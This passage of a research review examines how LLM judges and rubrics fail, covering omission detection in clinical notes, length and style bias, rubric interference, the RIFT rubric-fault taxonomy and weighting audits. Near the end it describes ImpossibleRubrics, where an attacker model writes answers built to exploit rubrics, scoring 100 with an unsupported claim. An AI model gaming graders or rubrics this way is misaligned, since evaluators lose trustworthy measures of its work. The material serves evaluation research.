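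Later work supports the broader finding that judges don't combine criteria as instructed. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measures how well a judge's overall verdicts follow from its own marks on the criteria, and concludes that many widely used judges don't faithfully apply the scheme they are given. For one judge on Arena-Hard-Auto, the marks left more than 90% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. Some unexplained variation can be legitimate. If the task was to write an email, a judge would be right to reject any answer without one, however good its other marks, but its verdicts would then fit a weighted sum poorly.

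Judges may also change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, which Feng and colleagues call situational preference. To test for it, they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers. On the harder set, the rate of contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%. Reusing the rubric made the judge more consistent, but if the rubric omits the email, the judge won't check for it in any comparison.

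### The objection that judges no longer favour length

Norman and colleagues give a reason to think that superficial appeal has become less of a problem. For each of their 21 judges, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench. Every correlation was below 0.011, which is close to zero. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, and recommend that people validating judges stop treating it as a leading concern under standard pairwise instructions.

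Their own table makes the explanation about generations doubtful, because the 2024 models in it also have tiny correlations (0.003 for GPT-4o and 0.010 for GPT-4o-mini). Yet when Feuer and colleagues compressed a model's answers, GPT-4o-mini cut that model's score by 63%. Both findings can be true. Compression may have removed useful explanation as well as words, and a judge that likes longer answers to some questions and shorter answers to others can show no correlation overall. But if the same judge gives such different results on the two tests, a correlation near zero can't show that form has stopped affecting its verdicts.

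The design also differs from LLMBar's, because MT-Bench pairs are ordinary answers and the longer one doesn't necessarily miss the task. The measure covers length but not other parts of form, such as headings, fluency or a confident tone. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions for the judges and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They caution that judges may still show the bias under other rubrics or tasks. Leaderboards that correct for length have a similar limit, since two answers of equal length can still differ in whether they contain the email.

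### When one criterion affects another

Giving a separate verdict on each criterion should keep style from influencing the other verdicts, but only if each verdict depends on its own criterion alone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this by comparing two ways of applying the same rubric. In isolation, the judge receives one criterion at a time. In joint evaluation, it receives the whole list and returns all its verdicts in one reply, which takes less computation.

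An ideal judge would satisfy the equation

*M*(*c*, *R*)[*r*] = *M*(*c*, *R*′)[*r*]

for any two lists of criteria *R* and *R*′ that both contain criterion *r*. Here *M* is the judge, *c* is the conversation it is marking, and each side is its verdict on *r*. The paper calls any departure from this rubric interference. It looks for interference by going from one criterion to the full list, by comparing smaller lists with larger ones, by changing the order, and by adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

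The main test used about 50 HealthBench conversations with at most ten criteria each, a tenth of the 500 conversations held out for testing. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together. All its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations, because one differing verdict is enough to rule out a full match. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched on 73.3% of criteria, and on every criterion in just 8% of conversations. Random variation explains little of these differences, since every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same evaluation.

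Criteria also interfere with each other in short lists. FLASK, a test of general instruction following, has three criteria per answer, each marked from 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B gave the same three marks in both modes for only 41% of answers. In the supplier rubric, the mark for "contains a sendable email" could therefore change because the judge is also marking clarity, structure and tone in the same reply. With a gate on that criterion, that one change would decide whether the guide scored nothing or kept its other points.

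These results don't show that the guide would benefit. The tests measure only whether verdicts change, and some changes can be improvements, since seeing the whole list might help a judge understand a vague criterion. To show that polish spills over into task completion, an experiment would have to leave the email out of every version, improve the guide's form, and check whether the judge became more likely to mark the email as present. The main results also come from open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much interference affects the strongest judges.

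The paper proposes training the judge to bring its joint verdicts closer to its isolated ones. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, this raised the share of answers whose joint and isolated verdicts fully matched from 22% to 59% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On HealthBench, the share for Qwen3-32B was 36% after training. The method needs no human labels, but it treats the isolated verdict as correct even when it is wrong. A judge that mistakes advice about a subject line for an email when it considers that criterion alone would learn to make the same mistake when it considers all the criteria together.

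### Checking a judge before using it

Repeating an evaluation is an easy way to check a judge, but it can mislead because a biased judge can still be consistent. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, meaning it gave almost the same verdicts every time. It also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges. When pairs are shown in both orders, each position should win half the time, but Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined consistency with position bias, though to a lesser degree. A judge that reliably prefers polish would pass the same repeatability check.

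Judges can also reach the same verdict each time while giving different reasons for it. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined judges that check whether an answer follows its instructions. For requirements that involve counting words, the judges' reasons were consistent only about 19% of the time, because the numbers they gave kept changing. For requirements to find particular items in a text, consistency was above 90%. The paper recommends using code to check anything a program can verify. In the supplier example, code could check the 150-word limit, and a judge could decide whether the text was an email that cancelled the order.

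Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that the advice has three parts: checking that the judge gives stable scores, comparing it with human experts, and using several judges instead of one. Large swings in repeated scores suggest that a rubric is too ambiguous, but Qwen's results show that stable scores aren't necessarily right.

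For the comparison with experts, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Norman and colleagues use one called Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance, given how often each party uses each label. Suppose 95 of 100 answers contain the requested email, and a lenient judge passes all 100. It agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0, because it hasn't identified a single failure. Someone who saw only the 95% might trust this judge to catch missing work.

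Readers can also make too much of the correction. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts on 84.9% of items, but its kappa was 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. Under their formula, however, 84.9% agreement with that level of chance agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, probably the handling of ties, since the percentage leaves out items that the experts called a tie.

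For setups with several judges, Google advises giving each criterion to a separate evaluator. According to Lagonsin, this is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which clear formatting or polished writing raises the marks for unrelated qualities. The results on rubric interference support the idea that separating criteria changes verdicts, but they don't prove that the separate verdicts are more accurate.

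Google also recommends running at least two different models on the same answers and comparing their scores. This can expose a fault that only one of them has, but not a preference they share. Style tracked the overall score almost perfectly for all four judges in Feuer and colleagues' panel. A more direct check would give the judges pairs like LLMBar's, which set a polished answer to a similar request against a plain answer to the actual request. Neither the validation steps Norman and colleagues propose nor Google's advice, as Lagonsin reports it, includes such a test.

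## Experiments on whether judges notice what is missing

The guide in the supplier example contains no false statements, but it leaves out the email. A judge that reads it looking for mistakes may find nothing to mark down. LLMBar made this kind of fault easier to see by pairing an answer that did the task with one that didn't. A judge that scores answers one at a time has to notice the omission without that comparison.

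### Clinical notes with one fact removed

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In three published audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges can detect omissions.

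Fox and colleagues needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. They couldn't use clinicians' existing notes as the standard, because all 98 that they audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. Instead, they extracted a list of facts from each transcript, repaired the note until it matched the list, and then made altered copies of the repaired note, each with one planted fault. In 293 pairs of repaired and altered notes, the altered note lacks a fact. In the other 202, it has something added or changed, which they call a commission.

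Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed the team's checks. The benchmark therefore records whether each deletion left no trace of the fact, a fragment of the original statement, or a full restatement elsewhere in the note. It also grades each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.

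The eight judge designs covered every combination of three two-way choices. Some judges checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked some judges once, and asked others eight times and combined the results. All eight used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off.

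The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the faulty note scores below its clean counterpart, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would get 0.5.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support only | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
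| Support only | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The 0.500 in the first row is unsurprising, since nobody told that judge to look for omissions. The result in the last row is more damaging, because that judge was explicitly told to look for missing information and had eight attempts at each note, but did only a little better than guessing.

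The best design scored higher when less of the fact survived: 0.690 when the fact was completely gone, 0.607 when a fragment remained and 0.526 when the note restated the fact elsewhere. It was also the only design in which severity mattered, scoring 0.683 on critical facts, 0.586 on supporting ones and 0.568 on peripheral ones. The overall figures are somewhat lower because they include the 57 pairs in which the note still states the fact under another heading and so has lost little information.

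In ordinary use, the judge has to assess a single note without a matching version free of omissions to compare it with. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two of the designs showed a similar contrast when a Gemini model was the judge, with scores of 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. On single notes, however, the better design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean ones, so the failure on single notes depends partly on the model. People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted faults, for both omissions and errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

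### Why stricter and finer rubrics don't solve it

When Fox and colleagues added completeness to the instructions of the judge that gives a single yes-or-no answer, the share of notes with omissions that it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3%. The share of clean notes it flagged also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%. The judge flagged far more notes overall but became only slightly better at distinguishing notes with omissions from clean ones.

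One change of wording did help a judge that the team runs in production. Its instructions said "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't improve detection of omissions, but adding an instruction to report them raised it from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. Asking a judge to report omissions therefore works better than merely not excluding them from the rubric.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar problem in chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. They counted an answer as incomplete if it left out information whose absence could lead to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. They compared three rubrics, from coarse to fine:

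- a three-point scale for whether the answer omits anything it shouldn't
- a five-point scale whose levels describe the potential for harm
- a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for the particular question, scored by the share met.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a version of Llama with extra medical training) and GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model from August 2025. MedExpert, one of the two datasets, has 540 answers for which clinicians recorded each omission and its severity. The other has 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

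DeLucia and colleagues report each judge's AUC, which stands for "area under the curve". Take one incomplete answer and one complete answer at random, with scores *s*<sub>inc</sub> and *s*<sub>com</sub>. Then

AUC = P(*s*<sub>inc</sub> < *s*<sub>com</sub>) + ½ P(*s*<sub>inc</sub> = *s*<sub>com</sub>)

An AUC of 1 means every incomplete answer scores below every complete one, and 0.5 means the scores distinguish them no better than chance. Fox and colleagues' paired measure works the same way but compares two versions of the same note.

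The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and none exceeded 0.56 on MedExpert. With a pass mark strict enough to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judge would save them almost no work.

GPT-5 Mini's results on MedExpert show why the apparent benefit of finer rubrics was misleading. Finer rubrics often seemed to help because they caught more of the incomplete answers. The figures for complete answers can be calculated from the precision that DeLucia and colleagues report and the share of answers that were incomplete (34%).

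| Rubric | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 52% | About 42% | 0.55 |
| Five-point scale | 93% | About 89% | 0.56 |
| Checklist | 100% | Nearly all | 0.50 |

If a judge takes a point off every answer, more incomplete answers fall below the pass mark, but so do more complete ones. AUC does not change, because it depends only on the order of the answers, which stays the same. The finer rubrics lowered scores in roughly this way, and the checklist led GPT-5 Mini to flag almost everything. Showing the judge worked examples often had a similar effect.

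DeLucia and colleagues say that AUC stayed flat in every case, but their HealthBench results don't quite support this. Llama's AUC there rose from 0.53 with the three-point scale to 0.65 with the five-point scale. On the three-point scale, Llama passed nearly every answer, which left many ties, and the five-point scale separated some of them. An AUC of 0.65 still means that about a third of the comparisons between a complete and an incomplete answer come out wrong, if each tie counts as half an error.

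A judge can also agree with a clinician that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. When both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified the same core omission as the clinician in only 24.6% of cases. Their explanations partly overlapped in another 45.2%, and the judge named something entirely different in the remaining 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that might fall on the abdomen, while the judge asked for warning signs and for conditions that make exercise unsafe.

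This matters when a system revises its answers using the judge's explanations. A judge might correctly call the supplier guide incomplete because it has no advice on refunds. The revised guide would then cover refunds but still not include the email.

The labels behind these results have some weaknesses. GPT-5 Mini classified the explanations, and the "clinician" scores for HealthBench came from GPT-4.1 applying criteria that clinicians had written. The judges reached high AUCs, from 0.85 to 0.93, when given those same criteria, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result as circular. It shows that models agree with one another when they check the same list, but it is weak evidence of whether they agree with clinicians.

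### Turning an omission into something the judge can check

Fox and colleagues suggest that "is anything missing?" is a hard question because an omission leaves no text to point at. A judge can quote a false statement, but it has to work out for itself what a note should have contained. Their solution is to list the contents first and then ask whether each item is present. The full procedure has five steps:

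1. A model reads the transcript without the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes facts that are duplicated or that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest by severity. About 38 remain.
3. The judge checks each fact against the note and marks it fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A further check looks again at the facts marked absent, using quotations from the note.
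5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A simpler version with only the list and the presence checks scored 0.786 on 131 omission pairs set aside for testing. On the same pairs, the best of the original eight designs scored between 0.531 and 0.649 in three runs.

Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of this gain to the list of facts and the rest to the separate verdicts. A judge that normally scored 0.570 reached 0.634 in a single run when it received the list but still returned one overall score. This result is a reason to be wary of giving a judge a whole rubric and asking for one rating, as some of the methods described earlier do.

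How the program combined the verdicts also made a large difference. When it averaged them, clean notes scored 0.953 and notes with an omission scored 0.929, since one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. With the false-alarm rate held at 2.1%, averaging detected 7.6% of the notes with omissions. The rule in step 5, which works as a gate, detected 20.6% using the same verdicts. The difference shows the dilution that the scoring arithmetic predicts.

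On all 293 omission pairs, the full procedure flagged 24.6% of the faulty notes and 39.7% of those missing a critical fact. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. It cost $0.45 per note, while a judge that makes one call cost about half a cent.

A cheaper method puts the same idea into a single prompt, found by an automatic search. The prompt tells the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It did poorly until the researchers let the model reason at length before answering. It then flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 58.9% of those missing a critical fact, with 6.2% false alarms. This version costs $0.046 per note. But it flags a note only by scoring it below 10, so a doctor has to search for the missing fact, whereas the five-step procedure names it.

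When the note restated the fact elsewhere, the procedure flagged none of those 57 notes and the prompt flagged four. The procedure is also weak at catching invented content, because an invented finding doesn't remove any listed fact. It averaged only 0.661 on added or altered content, well below all eight original designs. A training rubric made up mostly of presence checks could have the same weakness, so it needs accuracy checks as well.

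The test may favour the procedure because the procedure resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the benchmark. They answer that a basic method, which also lists and checks facts but uses its own prompts, scored 0.801 on the same held-out pairs. The procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed on 35 notes. A physician reviewed ten of these without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the procedure on all ten. But the physician was one of the study's authors, and no outside clinician has confirmed that the removed facts would count as failures in a real note.

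Results were less clear on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without one. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A developer who adopts either method would therefore have to calibrate it on answers like those it will judge.

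### What the judge needs to see

Lists of criteria didn't help in every case. On MedExpert, where a model wrote the checklist from the patient's question, no judge had an AUC above 0.51. One likely reason is that the model had to rely on its own medical knowledge to decide what a safe answer should contain, whereas a transcript already contains the facts that belong in a note. The supplier request is more like the transcript because the user explicitly asks for an email, but a judge can use that only if it sees the request.

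In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at a company called Hosho, tested the same judge with and without the material that the output was supposed to respect, such as the instruction or a source document. They used seven public datasets. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance.

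| Withheld material | Test | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | IFEval | Violated requirements found | 37.5% | 77.9% |
| Source document for a claim | LLM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 0.575 | 0.795 |
| News article behind a summary | FRANK | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Facts needed to answer a question | HaluEval | Balanced accuracy | 0.645 | 0.852 |
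| Facts needed in a dialogue | HaluEval | Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Long document behind a summary | HaluEval | Balanced accuracy | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The experiment in the first row comes closest to testing task completion. IFEval's instructions have requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Without the instruction, the judge had only a general list of requirement types that might apply, and it missed more than half of the violations. With the instruction it still missed 22%, so seeing the task is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the judge will check every part of it.

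The last two rows show much smaller gains, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't make use of such long material. In another test, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it was given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the answer, although it raised slightly more false alarms.

A more expensive judge didn't make up for a missing source document. On LLM-AggreFact, three judges whose list prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. On another dataset, RAGTruth, Claude Opus 4.8 without the source did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash with it. Three models are too few to establish a limit for every judge, but a model can't reliably check an answer against a document it hasn't been given.

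One RAGTruth example closely resembles a failure to do the requested task. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its retrieved passages didn't give enough information to say. When the judge saw only the reply, it found no error in any of three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot. Without the passages, the judge couldn't tell that the assistant had been given the answer, so the careful refusal looked acceptable.

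Kumar and colleagues also measured the harm done when a model revises its work to satisfy a judge that has not seen the task. Before revision, IFEval answers met 84% of their requirements. After one round of feedback from a judge that had seen only the answers, they met 70%. Models told to revise without feedback reached 87%, and those with feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions reached 88%. Feedback from the judge that had seen only the answers led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and violate 331 they had met, often because the judge had complained about things that were already right.

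A deployed judge usually sees the user's message, but some requirements may be in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that the judge doesn't receive. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge each request with its specific requirements removed. The share of requirements met fell by 8 points, while answers revised without feedback improved by about 6. If a company's standing instructions say that cancellation emails must quote the account number, the judge needs those instructions as well as the user's message.

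Extra material can also make a judge less accurate. On FRANK, adding a correct reference summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge began rejecting true sentences that the reference didn't include. A reference helped on HaluEval's questions, which have a single right answer. A cancellation email has many acceptable versions, so a judge that compares answers with one sample email might penalise a good email for being different.

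Most of these results rely on published labels or automatic checkers, though the FRANK figures depend on a second model to match complaints to errors. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, but the record is private and outsiders can't yet check it. Of the 81 specific predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set. The broad contrast between judges with and without the material held up much better than their more detailed theory.

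### From a missing fact to a missing email

None of these three studies measures how often judges fail to notice that the whole deliverable is missing. Fox and colleagues removed one fact from an otherwise full note, DeLucia and colleagues studied missing medical advice, and IFEval's requirements concern details such as length and wording. The refusal about the second floor is a single example.

A missing email should be easier to notice than a missing allergy in a long clinical note. Fox and colleagues' best design did better when the missing fact was critical and when no trace of it remained, and the requested email is usually the most important part of the answer. The near-chance scores on clinical notes therefore probably understate how well a judge would do in the supplier example, and they can't be used as an error rate for it.

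But the guide has related material where the email should be, perhaps including a sample subject line and a suggested closing sentence. Judges found omissions harder to detect when fragments of the missing fact remained, and these parts of an email could likewise make its absence harder to detect. LLMBar's neighbouring instructions, which often misled GPT-4, are closer to this case, but GPT-4 saw the right answer beside the wrong one, so it didn't have to notice the missing work unaided.

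A direct test would start with answers that contain both a usable email and some advice. Researchers would delete the email and leave only the advice, or replace the email with a few sample sentences or a template full of blanks. A judge would then score each version separately, along with the intact answers to measure false alarms. Researchers could ask the judge in half the trials whether the answer completes the task, and in the other half whether it contains an email to this supplier cancelling this order.

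## Audits of what rubrics check and how they weigh it

Researchers have also started to audit rubrics for missing criteria, badly chosen weights and other faults. Some audits examine only the criteria and their weights. Others measure how many points a rubric gives to answers written to fail the task.

### Nine faults a rubric can have

Aich and colleagues at Snorkel AI developed RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric faults. Three experts criticised rubrics in their own words, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on their comments. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, until new rubrics stopped revealing new kinds of fault. The 85 rubrics they studied came from five collections, some written by people and some by models.

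| Fault | What is wrong with the rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective Language | It uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts |
| Ungrounded Verification | It asks for a factual check but gives no answer, source or procedure |
| Non-Atomic | It bundles several demands into one criterion |
| Missing Criteria | It has no criterion for something the request requires |
| Rigid | It insists on one method or format where the request allows several |
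| Redundant Criteria | It scores the same quality more than once |
| Hackability | It gives top marks for piling up surface features |
| Misaligned | It grades the wrong objective or assumes something false about the task |
| Miscalibrated Weighting | It lets secondary points make up for failing the core requirement |

A rubric has Missing Criteria when the request implies at least one checkable requirement that no criterion covers. To find this fault, an auditor lists what the request requires, including the deliverable, any limits on it, and qualities that users take for granted, such as code that works, and then looks for a criterion for each item. For a request to return only JSON, a data format, containing a name and an age, a sound rubric checks that the output is valid JSON, has exactly those two fields, uses the right type of data in each, and includes no commentary. The original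 supplier rubric fails this audit because none of its five criteria mentions an email. Even if "helpfulness" is meant to cover the email, it doesn't mention it, so Missing Criteria is a better label than Subjective Language, which under RIFT's rules applies to requirements that the rubric mentions only vaguely.

A Misaligned rubric gives points for something the user didn't request, such as an extra deliverable, or is written for an audience or setting not mentioned in the request. It may also deduct points for good practice, such as a reasonable caveat. In the taxonomy's example, the user asks for a haiku about winter, and the rubric gives 5 points for at least five academic citations and 5 for a reference list in a particular style. In the supplier case, a criterion for "advice on keeping a good relationship with the supplier" would be Misaligned, and it would give the guide points that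 a good email wouldn't earn.

A Hackable rubric lets an answer earn full marks through length, keywords or the number of items without satisfying the request. In one example, the request is for a recommendation, but the rubric awards 5 points for at least ten advantages and 5 for at least ten disadvantages, so an answer could earn those points without recommending anything. Requiring a number of items isn't always a fault. When a request is for five study tips, RIFT accepts a rubric that gives a point for each tip that doesn't repeat another and includes a concrete example of how to use it.

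A rubric has Miscalibrated Weighting if it lets an answer fail a core requirement and still score implausibly well, or if it deducts too much for a minor failing. The taxonomy's example is the Palisade memo, which could score 15 out of 16 without a recommendation. To check for this, an auditor tests whether a successful answer and one that misses a major requirement get meaningfully different scores.

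The boundaries between some faults are still unsettled. The detailed definitions combine Misaligned and Rigid into a single fault and mention two labels, Self-Contradictory and Low Signal, that aren't among the final nine.

### Voting on which criteria are essential

To measure faults as well as name them, Aich and colleagues use the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel of *N* experts says whether a criterion is essential to the task. If *n*<sub>e</sub> of them say yes, then

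CVR = (*n*<sub>e</sub> − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 when everyone votes yes, 0 when the panel splits evenly, and −1 when everyone votes no. Suppose five experts vote on the six criteria of the extended supplier rubric:

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a sendable email | 5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 0.6 |
| Clarity | 3 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | −0.2 |
| Tone | 1 | −0.6 |
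| Structure | 0 | −1.0 |

A criterion counts as core if its ratio is above 0, which requires at least three of the five votes. The rubric's overall figure is the mean of the six ratios, which is 0 here.

This mean can show that a rubric contains unnecessary criteria, but it can't show that a necessary one is missing, because the panel votes only on listed criteria. If the developer deleted everything except accuracy and clarity, the mean would rise from 0 to 0.4, even though the rubric would no longer check for an email.

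A separate measure, representativeness, is better suited to finding omissions. The panel first works out the task's objectives from the request, without seeing the rubric. The measure then compares each objective's importance with its share of the rubric's points. If the panel lists "produce the email" as the main objective, a rubric that gives no points for it should score badly.

GPT-5.5 simulates the whole panel. It reads the task, invents five experts with one-line profiles, and votes as each of them. For a review of how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, it invented a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a protocol officer and a documentation auditor. Because one model casts all five votes, all five can be wrong if it misunderstands the task, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it would be from five people.

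### Damaging rubrics on purpose

Aich and colleagues tested whether such measurements can identify what is wrong with a rubric. They started with 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. They planted eight kinds of fault in these rubrics and tested weighting separately. For each of the 60 rubrics, they made one damaged copy per kind of fault, altering about half of the criteria. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made copies for each kind with about a quarter and three quarters of the criteria altered. This produced 480 + 240 = 720 damaged rubrics.

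They calculated 17 measurements for each rubric, such as the mean content validity ratio, representativeness and the number of criteria. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measurements to predict which fault they had planted. On the 480 half-damaged copies, its predictions were right 75.0% of the time for tasks left out of its training, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes were confusions between Misaligned and Rigid, or between Subjective Language and Ungrounded Verification.

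They also showed Claude Opus 4.8 the request and the rubric and asked it to name the fault directly. It was right 56.7% of the time. It labelled too many rubrics Misaligned, never identified Ungrounded Verification, and recognised an undamaged rubric as sound only 18% of the time. A model asked what is wrong with a rubric is therefore likely to report a fault even when there is none.

The two results aren't directly comparable because the classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Opus saw only one version. Opus also had a ninth option, "none", and its score includes the 60 undamaged rubrics. Without those, it was right about 61% of the time. A developer auditing a new rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing flaws without one would require norms from a large population of rubrics.

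This limits the audit most for Missing Criteria. When the researchers deleted half of the criteria, the clearest change was in the rubric's length, which fell by 7.3 criteria on average. That is easy to see beside the original, but a short rubric isn't necessarily incomplete. Representativeness fell by only 0.38 in units of Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by how much the change varies between rubrics. Making half the criteria Hackable lowered the mean content validity ratio by 2.83 in the same units. The effect of deletion may be small partly because the criteria were deleted at random, and those left often still covered the main objectives. The experiment didn't test what happens when only the criterion for the deliverable is missing.

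Some measurements also improve when a rubric gets worse. When the researchers merged pairs of criteria, average relevance to the task's objectives rose because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. A developer who selects rubrics by average relevance could therefore choose merged criteria, which are hard for judges to apply.

### Weights that disagree with the panel

A rubric can have the right criteria but the wrong weights. To check the weights in the 60 human-written rubrics, Aich and colleagues ranked each rubric's criteria by weight and by the number of "essential" votes from the panel, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings match, and a negative value means that heavier criteria tended to get fewer votes. They could calculate the correlation for only 48 rubrics, because in each of the other 12, all the criteria received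 the same number of votes.

The average correlation was +0.195, so the experts' weights followed the panel's votes only loosely. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics, which the paper describes as weighting their criteria backwards. A negative correlation doesn't mean the whole order is reversed, however. A few criteria can move the correlation from slightly positive to slightly negative when the list is short and there are only six possible vote totals.

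The disagreement may not be the experts' mistake either. People with experience of the work set the weights, while a model playing five roles supplied the votes. An expert might also have good reason to give an essential criterion little weight. Saving a file under the right name may be essential, because nobody can find the work otherwise, but almost every answer gets it right. The finding shows that some expert weights deserve a second look, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics are wrong.

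Failure score retention, the share of points that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion, averaged 0.950. Much of this comes from the length of the rubrics rather than from badly chosen weights. They had about 14 criteria on average, and with 14 equal weights any single failure would leave 93% of the points. The calculation also leaves out gates and other non-additive rules, so a rubric that rejects any answer without the deliverable could still appear too lenient.

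Snorkel AI works on evaluation data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that rubrics need careful auditing. The finding needs to be repeated with human panels before anyone treats 10 in 48 as a typical rate.

Another experiment shows that auditors have to examine weights separately from wording. The researchers took 35 rubrics and moved points from core criteria to the other criteria without changing the wording. The correlation between weights and votes fell from +0.19 to −0.52 after the smallest shift, and the share of points on core criteria eventually fell from 72% to 8%. Of the 17 measurements used in the main experiment, only representativeness changed, and it is the only one whose formula uses the weights.

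### Testing a rubric with an answer known to fail

A developer can also test a rubric by having a judge score an answer that is known to miss the task. For example, the developer can delete the email from an answer that also contains advice, as suggested earlier for testing judges, and compare the scores of the two versions. Removing the email should lower the score enough that the answer now loses a comparison or misses the pass mark. If it doesn't, the developer can check the marks on individual criteria to see whether the rubric has no criterion for the email, gives that criterion too little weight, or has one that the judge misapplied.

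This test finds only the failures that the developer thought to include. To find others, researchers give the rubric to a second model and ask it to write an answer that scores well, whether or not the answer is any good.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used such attacks to test rubrics written by language models. Its benchmark has 169 tasks that press for a confident conclusion the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task comes with a certificate, a hidden list of what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The benchmark also has 48 answerable tasks as controls, to detect rubrics that reward refusing everything.

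The test has four steps. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores that answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Opus 5 compares the attacking answer with the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if

score(attack) ≥ score(honest answer), and the attack violates the certificate.

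One task is to give a single definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials of prevention and give no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric with 15 points for a percentage to one decimal place, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for answering 0.0% because no trials existed. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents don't support any figure, scored 36.

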